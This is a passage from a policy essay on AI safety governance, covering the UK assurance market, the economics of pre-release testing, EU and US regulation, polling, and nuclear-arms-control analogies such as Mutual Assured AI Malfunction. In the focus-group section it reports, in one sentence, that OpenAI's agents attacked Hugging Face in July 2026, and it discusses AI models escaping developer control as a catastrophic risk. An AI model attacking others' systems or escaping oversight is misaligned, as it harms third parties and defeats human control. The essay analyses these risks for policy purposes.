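Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* explains that the consultancy's £6.53 billion forecast extends recent growth, which works out at about 18.5% a year from 2024. That is possible, though young markets often grow fast and then slow down. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts from the same £1.01 billion but forecasts nearly three times as much, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

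The higher figure looks very optimistic. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added by the whole British AI sector at £11.8 billion, so assurance alone would have to grow to more than one and a half times the size of the entire sector in 2024. If assurance stayed at its present size relative to the sector, roughly 9%, the sector would have to reach about £220 billion. The AI sector doubled in 2024, so nobody can rule this out. But the forecast would then depend mostly on an AI boom, and would be little evidence of demand for safety.

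It also doesn't show whether the checks are any good. The UK government admits that the quality of the services on sale is unclear, and that no body accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, certifies competence in AI assurance. Auditors also struggle to get information, because clients fear leaking commercial secrets. Most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation. A bank that has its chatbot audited to avoid an embarrassing headline has no reason to ask whether the chatbot's developer could lose control of a future model, and it could not give the auditor access to the developer's laboratory anyway.

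The industry could still help safety by creating companies that profit from stricter rules. DSIT noted that British customers buying assurance were increasingly looking to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, so foreign laws were creating business for British auditors while Britain had no comparable law. The market may stay small on its own. The Ada Lovelace Institute has argued that certification schemes will need support such as public subsidies, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*.

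### Who pays for an accident?

An accident can ruin an AI business. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting its cars' safety. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, though it gave costs and competition as its reasons.

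Often, however, other people bear most of the losses when a company's product fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations in hospitals. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, not counting Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's share price recovered within a year. The fault did not involve AI, but a widely used AI model could fail in the same way.

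According to Frontier Economics, companies buy less assurance than would be good for the country partly because some of the benefits go to people who did not pay for them. Economists call these benefits positive externalities.

### Two weeks of testing or five

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A developer has finished a model with a 16% chance of failing badly. A failure would cost the developer £50 million in refunds and lost customers, and would cost other people £450 million that they could not recover. Each week of testing costs £1.5 million and halves the remaining risk.

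| Week of testing | Risk afterwards | Developer's expected saving | Everyone's expected saving, including the developer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | £4 million | £40 million |
| 2 | 4% | £2 million | £20 million |
| 3 | 2% | £1 million | £10 million |
| 4 | 1% | £0.5 million | £5 million |
| 5 | 0.5% | £0.25 million | £2.5 million |
| 6 | 0.25% | £0.125 million | £1.25 million |

The first week cuts the risk by 8 percentage points, which saves the developer an expected £4 million (8% of £50 million), so the developer pays £1.5 million for it. The third week would save only £1 million, less than the week would cost. A developer that cares only about profit therefore releases the model after two weeks, with a 4% risk of failure.

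For society as a whole, testing is worth its cost through the fifth week. The three weeks of testing that the developer skips would cost £4.5 million and prevent £17.5 million of expected damage, but the developer would bear only £1.75 million of that damage.

Competition can eliminate even the first two weeks of testing. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, and each week of delay costs the developer another £3 million in lost customers, then the first week costs £4.5 million and saves £4 million, so the developer does no testing. Five weeks would still be best for society, because the lost customers go to the rival. A law that made both companies test for five weeks would solve the problem, since neither could win customers by skipping the tests. A law that bound only one company would leave that company worse off.

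Growth can therefore justify making a model reliable, protecting customers' data and paying for the audits that large buyers ask for. It justifies much less of the testing that mainly protects people who aren't customers, and very little delay when competitors are close behind. Limits on capability are the hardest to justify by growth, because customers pay for capability.

Making the developer liable for more of the £450 million would give it a reason to test for longer. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a loss of control did £500 billion of damage, liability would give a developer worth £10 billion reason to take only £10 billion of that damage into account.

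### What Europe delayed and what it kept

The European Union tried to get safety and growth from the same law, the AI Act. According to the European Commission's official introduction, also titled *AI Act*, the law addresses the risks of AI and "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". It has two main sets of duties, one covering "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and one covering general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT.

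Within two months of the Act's publication in July 2024, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the Commission a report on Europe's weak competitiveness. He complained that the EU had around 100 laws aimed at technology and often regulated risks before they had appeared. One example was the Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A year later, he asked the EU to pause the high-risk rules until people better understood their drawbacks.

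Lawmakers largely did so in May 2026, when they adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable guide that its research service keeps up to date, most high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

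The high-risk rules were delayed partly for competitiveness and partly because the official technical standards were late. The easiest way for companies to show that they comply is to follow these standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026. Enforcing the rules on time would have required companies to comply before the standards were finished.

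People who think the Act is too demanding gained little from the amendments. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU mainly gave itself more time. That is fairly good for safety, since the postponed duties remain law, but lawmakers who have moved a deadline once may find it easier to move it again. The amendments even tightened the Act in places. They expanded the restrictions on non-consensual intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to *EU AI Act implementation* by ALFIE, a European research project.

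The rules on general-purpose models, which Draghi had originally criticised, survived. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice that explains these duties lists loss of control among the risks, as does California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

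These rules probably survived partly because of who has to follow them. The strictest duties fall on a few very large companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers. A minister worried about European growth would want to help the European firms first. Another, more innocent explanation is that model developers already had a code to follow and did not need to wait for standards.

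The European record is the best evidence that the pursuit of growth does not always strip AI safety of its substance. By the report's six tests, Europe has kept its scope and gained authority, though it has postponed much of its strictness. Independence is less certain, because developers do most of the risk assessment, although the Commission can check it. The Act also exempts much of the research and testing done before a product reaches the market, so the Commission may find it hard to deal with accidents inside a laboratory. The Act is more durable than a president's order, because a law that binds 27 countries is harder to repeal, but lawmakers rewrote it before its high-risk rules had applied.

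### The American version

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 relied on both the trust argument and the fear of falling behind. Officials wrote that hospitals and other large organisations were slow to adopt AI partly because of distrust and a lack of clear standards. They recommended research into how models work and how to control them, and support for people developing ways to test them. All of this belongs in the first two weeks of the example, since it makes AI a better product.

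The same plan advised federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money on AI, and to avoid states whose rules were too burdensome. The administration believed that safety research would help America win the race, but that rules restricting companies would hinder it.

In December 2025, Trump went further and signed an order against state AI laws. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. He argued that companies, especially start-ups, could not cope with 50 different sets of rules.

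Complying with different state laws costs companies money, and filing the same report in several formats doesn't make them any safer. A single national law would solve this problem whether it was strict or lax. Trump asked his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He also told them to leave state child safety laws alone, so he accepted that some harms justify having different laws in different states.

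The order was not very effective at stopping legislation. A president cannot repeal a state's laws, and New York's governor signed a frontier AI law within two weeks. Still, the order shows how little the growth argument protects safety rules that burden companies. The administration changed course on frontier models only in 2026, after Mythos alarmed the security agencies.

### Britain's missing bill

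In February 2025, The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed Labour's promised bill on the most powerful AI models because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. They had still not introduced the bill in October 2026, when *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

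On 6 December 2026, a week after Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a new AI law. He said it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks disappear, according to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* that his main reason was that companies might respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Reynolds also opposed legally requiring independent tests before release. Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had called shortly before for such tests to become normal.

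Reynolds's fear has the same structure as the two-developer example. If Britain alone demands more testing, people everywhere benefit from safer models, but only Britain risks losing access to them. Constantin notes that officials also worry a new regulator could lead companies to end the early access they now voluntarily give the AI Security Institute.

Regulation could drive AI companies out of Britain, but this risk is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice and still sell their models there, under stricter rules than Britain has proposed. The EU's economy is about five times the size of Britain's, so a company could more easily leave the British market. But Britain is a rich country, and a company that left would lose its customers there to competitors. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, argues that Parliament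 can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

His committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had used the growth argument to reach the opposite conclusion from Reynolds. It identified ten gaps in British protection, including no legal access to models, no safety evidence before release and no power to stop a dangerous model. The MPs thought that filling these gaps would make people trust AI enough to use it, while Reynolds thought a law might leave people with worse AI. Neither side can settle this, because nobody knows how much adoption depends on trust or how many companies would leave.

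Ministers have meanwhile sought some of the missing powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for which they proposed a new clause in October. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes it, a cyber security law may let officials carry out tests that the business secretary does not want an AI law to require.

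## Can public concern give governments their own reason to act on AI safety?

Ministers who reject an AI law because it might hurt growth still have to win elections. If enough voters fear AI, a government has a reason to act even when safety earns no money and no foreign enemy is involved. In 2026 most Americans wanted stricter rules on AI, but very few of them based their vote on the issue. Three states have passed laws that make developers of the most powerful models disclose more about the risks, but the laws don't limit how much risk developers may take.

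### Solving the problem or seeming to

The German sociologist Claus Offe argued in *Contradictions of the Welfare State* (1984) that the growth and legitimation imperatives can conflict. A modern state has to keep private investment profitable and also persuade voters that it serves everybody, not just investors. When it can't do both, it may side with the investors and try to hide this. For example, a government might try to attract AI companies' data centres while promising voters that humans will always stay in control.

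Murray Edelman, an American political scientist, explained in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) why the public often doesn't notice when a law is weakly enforced. Few people have time to follow what a regulator does. When a legislature passes a law with a reassuring name, they assume somebody is dealing with the problem and stop paying attention. The regulated companies keep watching because they have money at stake, and they bargain with officials over how strictly to enforce the law until they get terms they can accept.

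Public fear can therefore lead to either a real pollution law or a purely symbolic measure. Hausknost would add that voters also block measures that burden them. One can tell real measures from symbolic ones by asking whether they make a company do anything it would not have done anyway, and whether anyone checks that it complies.

### What Americans say they want

About 8 in 10 American adults think it is "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, President Trump's main reason for not slowing down. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. In the same poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and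 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters feared that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, and 84% saw it as a threat to American workers, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

Support for AI regulation is growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Navigator advises Democrats, but its figure for Republicans, 61%, matches the share of Republican voters who wanted stricter rules in the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

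Voters seem to prefer safety rules for advanced AI to a ban on more powerful systems. The AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to an outright ban on more powerful AI by 66% to 21%. When the only choices were a ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban.

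People also say they would give something up for safety. Change Research surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February for *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) and found that they preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. But they didn't have to give anything up to say so, and they might feel differently if a rule delayed a product they used or put them out of work.

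### How few people vote on it

After the November 2026 midterm elections, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their choice. In a discussion covered by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said AI came last, at 1%. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies.

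Other polls also show that AI is a low priority. When Reuters/Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 adults in August to name the country's most important problem, 22% chose the economy, unemployment and jobs. AI was not among the listed answers, and only 7% chose "other". These questions may understate concern about AI somewhat, since a truck driver who expects to lose his job to a self-driving truck would probably answer "jobs".

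A politician can estimate roughly how many votes the issue could win. In a state with a million voters, 1% is 10,000 people. If they divide as Navigator's respondents did, 6,600 want more regulation and 1,200 want less, so a candidate who promises more regulation gains at most a net 5,400 votes, or about half a percentage point. That could decide a close race, but a promise to lower electricity bills would probably win more votes. The candidate also has to consider the money on the other side. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, started with about $100 million and has supported candidates from both parties. Edelman described much the same situation, in which a small industry follows an issue closely while most of the public gives it little attention.

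Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked roughly 1,270 adults in October which party would handle it better. Democrats got 26%, Republicans 19%, and 49% chose neither, the highest share to do so on any of the poll's 13 issues. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found a larger Democratic lead, 42% to 29%, but respondents who saw no difference between the parties had to volunteer that answer because it was not offered. Many people apparently pick a party on AI only when they are not offered the option of choosing neither.

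### Are the parties moving apart?

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, although majorities of both want more regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But the two groups rated human control as about equally important.

In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied how state politicians approached AI before they had firm party lines to follow. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early bills often won support from both parties, because neither party owned the issue and sponsors could attach a bill to whichever policy field was least controversial, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". This tactic became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already fought over,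 as lobbyists coordinated, and as legislators moved from studying AI to restricting it.

The survey is weak evidence, since only about 2% of the legislators contacted took part, but the debates support the same conclusion. They also suggest that presenting safety as a matter of security or growth may win over one party but put off the other, because the parties have long-standing positions on both subjects.

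In March, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) described AI as an issue that had not yet become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. They ran an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to try to explain why.

### Which message works?

No sound experiment seems to have directly compared security, economic and safety arguments for regulating AI. The closest evidence is eight questions about federal oversight in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*. Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and was lowest for national security testing of the most capable models. This gives some reason to doubt that security is the best public argument. But the questions differed in the policies and answers they offered as well as in their wording, so it is unclear how much of the 19-point gap came from the word "security".

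*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, did worst in every demographic group.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups, reported in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026). Participants in the first round heard about warnings from technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and saw the catastrophic risks as speculation. Participants in the second round heard a simple account of the attack instead. Most had not known about it, and many were horrified. Focus groups are too small to measure the effect, but hearing about a real incident evidently made the danger easier to believe.

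In an experiment on 2,142 Americans, messages about AI's benefits for the environment reduced support for regulating AI (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*). Advocates who present safety as a way to enjoy more of AI's benefits may also reduce that support, although the experiment did not test their argument.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulations whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature mattered. On average, people preferred safety to innovation and government authority to private authority. The experiment does not show which arguments would make people care enough to demand such regulations.

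### Three state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, puts its main duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, for instance because a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

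New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and requires similar frameworks, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and, from 2028, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this a first for a state law.

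The weak point of this approach is that developers write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little can easily keep its promises. The California law also doesn't necessarily require companies to report a loss of control that hurts nobody, which probably helps explain why an attack on another company's computers could fall outside the state rules. The fines are also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, while the EU could fine the same company €15 million.

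Legislators in California and New York passed stricter AI safety bills than their governors would sign. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring it closer to the law California had since enacted.

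The table compares the three laws first with having no state law and then with the stricter bills of 2024 and 2025.

| Test | Compared with no state law | Compared with the stricter bills |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Better: covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | About the same |
| Strictness | Slightly better: developers must follow their own frameworks | Worse: no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
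| Authority | Better: states can fine developers | Worse: much smaller fines |
| Independence | Better from 2028, when the Illinois audits start | Mixed: California dropped its audits, but Illinois requires them |
| Openness | Better: public frameworks and reports on new models | About the same |
| Durability | Better: only legislators can repeal them | No change |

Trump's 2025 order against state AI laws cannot repeal them, but Congress could override all three with a weak national law. States would still have some influence. Sanders (2026), in *States are the Stewards of the People’s Trust in AI*, points out that they also buy AI systems, regulate insurance and run schools, so they can set conditions for companies that want their business.

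Public pressure only partly explains these laws. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill even though polls showed support for it, then asked a group of academics for advice, and their report shaped SB 53. Public approval made it easier to pass a law, but experts and companies had more influence over what it required.

### Votes about bills, water and land

The public had more direct control on 3 November 2026, when people in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side that wanted limits won 40 of them. Voters passed 27 measures, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They rejected 13 that would have helped data centres or expressed support for them.

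These votes had little to do with AI safety. In Grove City, Ohio, developers now need voters' approval for any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or uses over 500,000 gallons of water daily. The rule applies to a data centre whether it trains a dangerous model or streams films. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters named water, electricity, land and noise as their worries. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) similarly describes anger over utility costs and pollution.

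Unease about AI probably made people less willing to put up with the nuisance of data centres. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would increase surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who took part in the same discussion, thought wider anxieties about AI influenced how people saw data centres, but warned against dismissing their practical objections as irrational.

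The score of 40 to 1 is weaker evidence of national opinion than it seems, because 21 of the measures were in Ohio and towns tend to hold such votes where a dispute already exists. Still, seven in ten people opposed having a data centre nearby in a national Gallup poll reported in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Politicians have noticed this opposition. Mills reports that the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

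A local ban on data centers does not make any model safer, since the developer can build in the next county. If enough places banned them, computing power would become scarce and AI development would slow down, but careful developers would slow down as much as careless ones.

### Leicht's argument and the trouble with coalitions

Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025) that the method behind the movement's early successes no longer works. In 2023, politicians knew that they didn't understand AI, so experts could recommend safety measures while explaining it to them. The British institute was one result. By 2025, politicians knew more about AI and overestimated how much they knew. They could also look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, so experts no longer seemed neutral.

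Safety advocates therefore needed political power, and Leicht thought they had almost none. People supported safety rules in polls but ranked other issues far higher. Republicans associated the subject with Biden, and Democrats did not care enough to fight for it. Slowing down AI is too expensive to pass through a quiet deal between the parties. Changing the name to "AI security" would not help, because officials would soon notice that the same people were asking for the same things.

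Much of Leicht's argument has held up. The Cygnal poll supports his point about priorities, and the US government acted in 2026 because a model frightened it, after years of expert warnings had achieved little. But Leicht underestimated state laws. He advised advocates not to use their political influence on them, since he thought they could hardly affect what the big developers did. By the end of 2026, they were the main American rules requiring those developers to publish anything about catastrophic risk. Experts can also still persuade some governments. When the British prime minister's own institute issued a warning, he quoted it to MPs within days.

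The obvious alternative is a mass coalition with the unions, parents and environmentalists who already dislike AI. Leicht also warned against this, particularly against alliances opposing data centres, because opponents would blame safety advocates for everything their allies did. Such a coalition could also dilute safety as much as a defence ministry would. For *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, Low (2026) interviewed staff at environmental groups and analysed the groups' reports on AI. Their agenda centres on energy, climate and justice, which are reasonable concerns for environmentalists but would leave others to deal with loss of control.

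Suppose a developer planning a data centre in an Ohio town offers the town its own power plant, recycled cooling water and a new school. Most opponents now have what they wanted, so they stop protesting. The campaigner who marched with them over AI safety has gained nothing, because the developer can still train any model it likes.

The movement would struggle without allies, though. A few thousand experts can't deliver many votes, and Dryzek's account of the welfare state suggests that a government gives outsiders something when it needs their acceptance. Some possible allies also want more than cheap electricity. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, has called for a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before their release. A coalition is most likely to stay interested in safety if its members agree early on a demand like this one, which a developer can't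 meet by offering local benefits such as a new school.

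## Can rival states agree on safety once AI is a security matter?

A domestic campaign can win stricter rules for local developers, but it has no influence over a model trained in a rival country. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They have not publicly defined an incident, and neither has agreed to limit what its developers build. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that rivals can agree on ways to prevent accidents with a technology they both consider vital, but very rarely agree to do without it.

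### Humanity or the nation

People who feared the atomic bomb could see it as a threat to all of humanity, which meant that states had to restrain themselves together. They could also see the threat as an enemy with more bombs, in which case each state had to build its own as fast as possible. Macrosecuritization succeeds when governments accept that humanity is what needs protection and act accordingly.

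Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, studied why such agreement so often fails. His dissertation abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, attributes the failure to rivalry between the great powers. When leaders think mainly about national survival, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and they build up their own power while the danger to everyone remains. Whether they think this way depends on how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups can influence the government, and what leaders believe about the threat. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, had already warned that national security policy could make such threats worse.

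Sears did not think failure was inevitable. He counted the protection of the ozone layer and the 1972 ban on biological weapons as at least partial successes.

However, Sears defined macrosecuritization failure partly as states failing to do enough about the danger, so saying that such failure leaves humanity in danger only repeats the definition. The important question is whether states would have behaved more safely if their leaders had worried less about each other. Sears's oldest case is a good place to look for an answer, because in 1946 only one country had the bomb.

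### The offer of 1946

In the winter after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to ask the United Nations to work on controlling atomic energy. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created a commission to propose how states could eliminate atomic weapons.

American officials then produced a radical plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The report argued that inspection alone would not work. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, which can go into a bomb, so an inspector at a national reactor would have to guess what its owners intended. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant in national hands would then be illegal, whatever its stated purpose. The authority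 would also spread its plants across many countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that states breaking the rules must always be punished, and that permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko of the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before setting up controls. He also refused to give up the veto.

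Each proposal required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners survey its territory for uranium while the Americans still had the only bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy those bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were secretly building their own.

Meanwhile, both governments prepared for the talks to fail. Soviet scientists continued their own bomb project, and in July American forces tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 1 August, Truman signed a law that kept atomic secrets even from Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

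Much of this fits Sears's theory, including the part about leaders' beliefs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years to catch up, while many scientists expected it to take about five. Officials who believed Groves had little reason to compromise quickly.

It is much harder to show that a different attitude in Washington would have saved the plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he was unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors. Macrosecuritization requires at least two governments to change their minds, and each can wait for the other to go first.

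Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear powers are unwilling to disarm not only because of rivalry but also because of ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find the existing explanations unconvincing and look at how people think about time, since anyone who warns that humanity could perish is asking others to treat its future as finite. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry that Sears's approach might globalise power instead of safeguarding humanity, since a government that claims to act for the whole species can justify almost anything.

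Fear between rival states has also produced some useful agreements. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. In the 1960s, American officials publicly described the coded locks on their nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviets would copy them, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans. Neither measure required the two sides to trust each other's intentions or give up any weapons.

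The ban on biological weapons went further, but the United States had already renounced its own weapons in 1969 after deciding it had little need for them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. AI is a worse candidate for such a ban because every major power wants it.

### What a lead is good for

Sears's thesis also supports an objection to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for America to build a long lead over China and use part of it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner treats China as the main threat and the United States as the country to protect. The objection is that a government convinced its survival depends on being ahead will never feel far enough ahead to slow down.

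Fears about a rival's weapons have been wrong before. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States had more missiles.

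Aschenbrenner argues that America could offer China a deal once it had a clear lead in AI. The American offer of 1946 is about the closest thing to a test of this idea. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons and offered to share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Its large lead made the offer less attractive to the Soviet government, which believed the deal would keep it permanently behind and hurried to catch up.

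But the critics haven't shown that governments would respond to an appeal to humanity either. If Washington slowed down and Beijing did not, Aschenbrenner's fears would come true. The disagreement also depends on a technical question. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers could learn to control very powerful systems in a matter of months if they had the time, which would make a lead valuable. If the problem takes decades, a lead of a year or two does little good, and an agreement to stop becomes much more important. (Protecting AI models from theft makes sense on either view.)

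### Restraint through fear of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) offers a way for rival states to restrain each other without trust. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI system far more capable than people, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone could suffer if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missile strikes on data centres.

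Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to race ahead, so it might accept limits and let others inspect its work. They think the threat already exists and recommend making it more stable, for instance by building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance on how states would escalate. Unlike Aschenbrenner, they oppose a secret national project to win the race, because it would invite an attack.

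The argument is attractive because it turns national fear, which Sears saw as the obstacle, into a reason for restraint. But timing is a problem, because sabotage works only before the rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack.

Suppose a spy service has a 20% chance each month of discovering a rival's secret attempt. If the attempt takes a year, the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. If AI speeds up the research and the attempt takes only three months, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The 20% is invented, but the deterrent will weaken as AI research gets faster unless spying improves at the same rate.

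It's also unclear what would count as an attempt. A data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or serving millions of chatbot users, whereas a reactor making bomb material is distinctive. A state therefore risks acting too late if it waits for certainty, or starting a war over an ordinary product launch if it acts on suspicion. A company that doesn't think its model is dangerous won't feel deterred, but it could still lose control of it.

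There is no public evidence that an American or Chinese developer has slowed down for fear of foreign sabotage, though a government that had held back for this reason probably would not announce it. The threat of sabotage seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement.

### One word for safety and security

Any agreement has to include China, where one word, *ānquán*, means both safety and security. When an official translation quotes a Chinese leader warning of AI "safety risks", the original term may cover anything from faulty software to political unrest.

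Since 2014, Xi Jinping has promoted a doctrine usually translated as "holistic national security". It originally named 11 kinds of security, from military to ecological, and officials have since added more, including AI. The foundation of them all is political security, which means above all the rule of the Communist Party. Under another standard formula, officials must coordinate development and security. The Chinese government therefore openly ties AI safety to both growth and state security, a position Western governments took years to reach.

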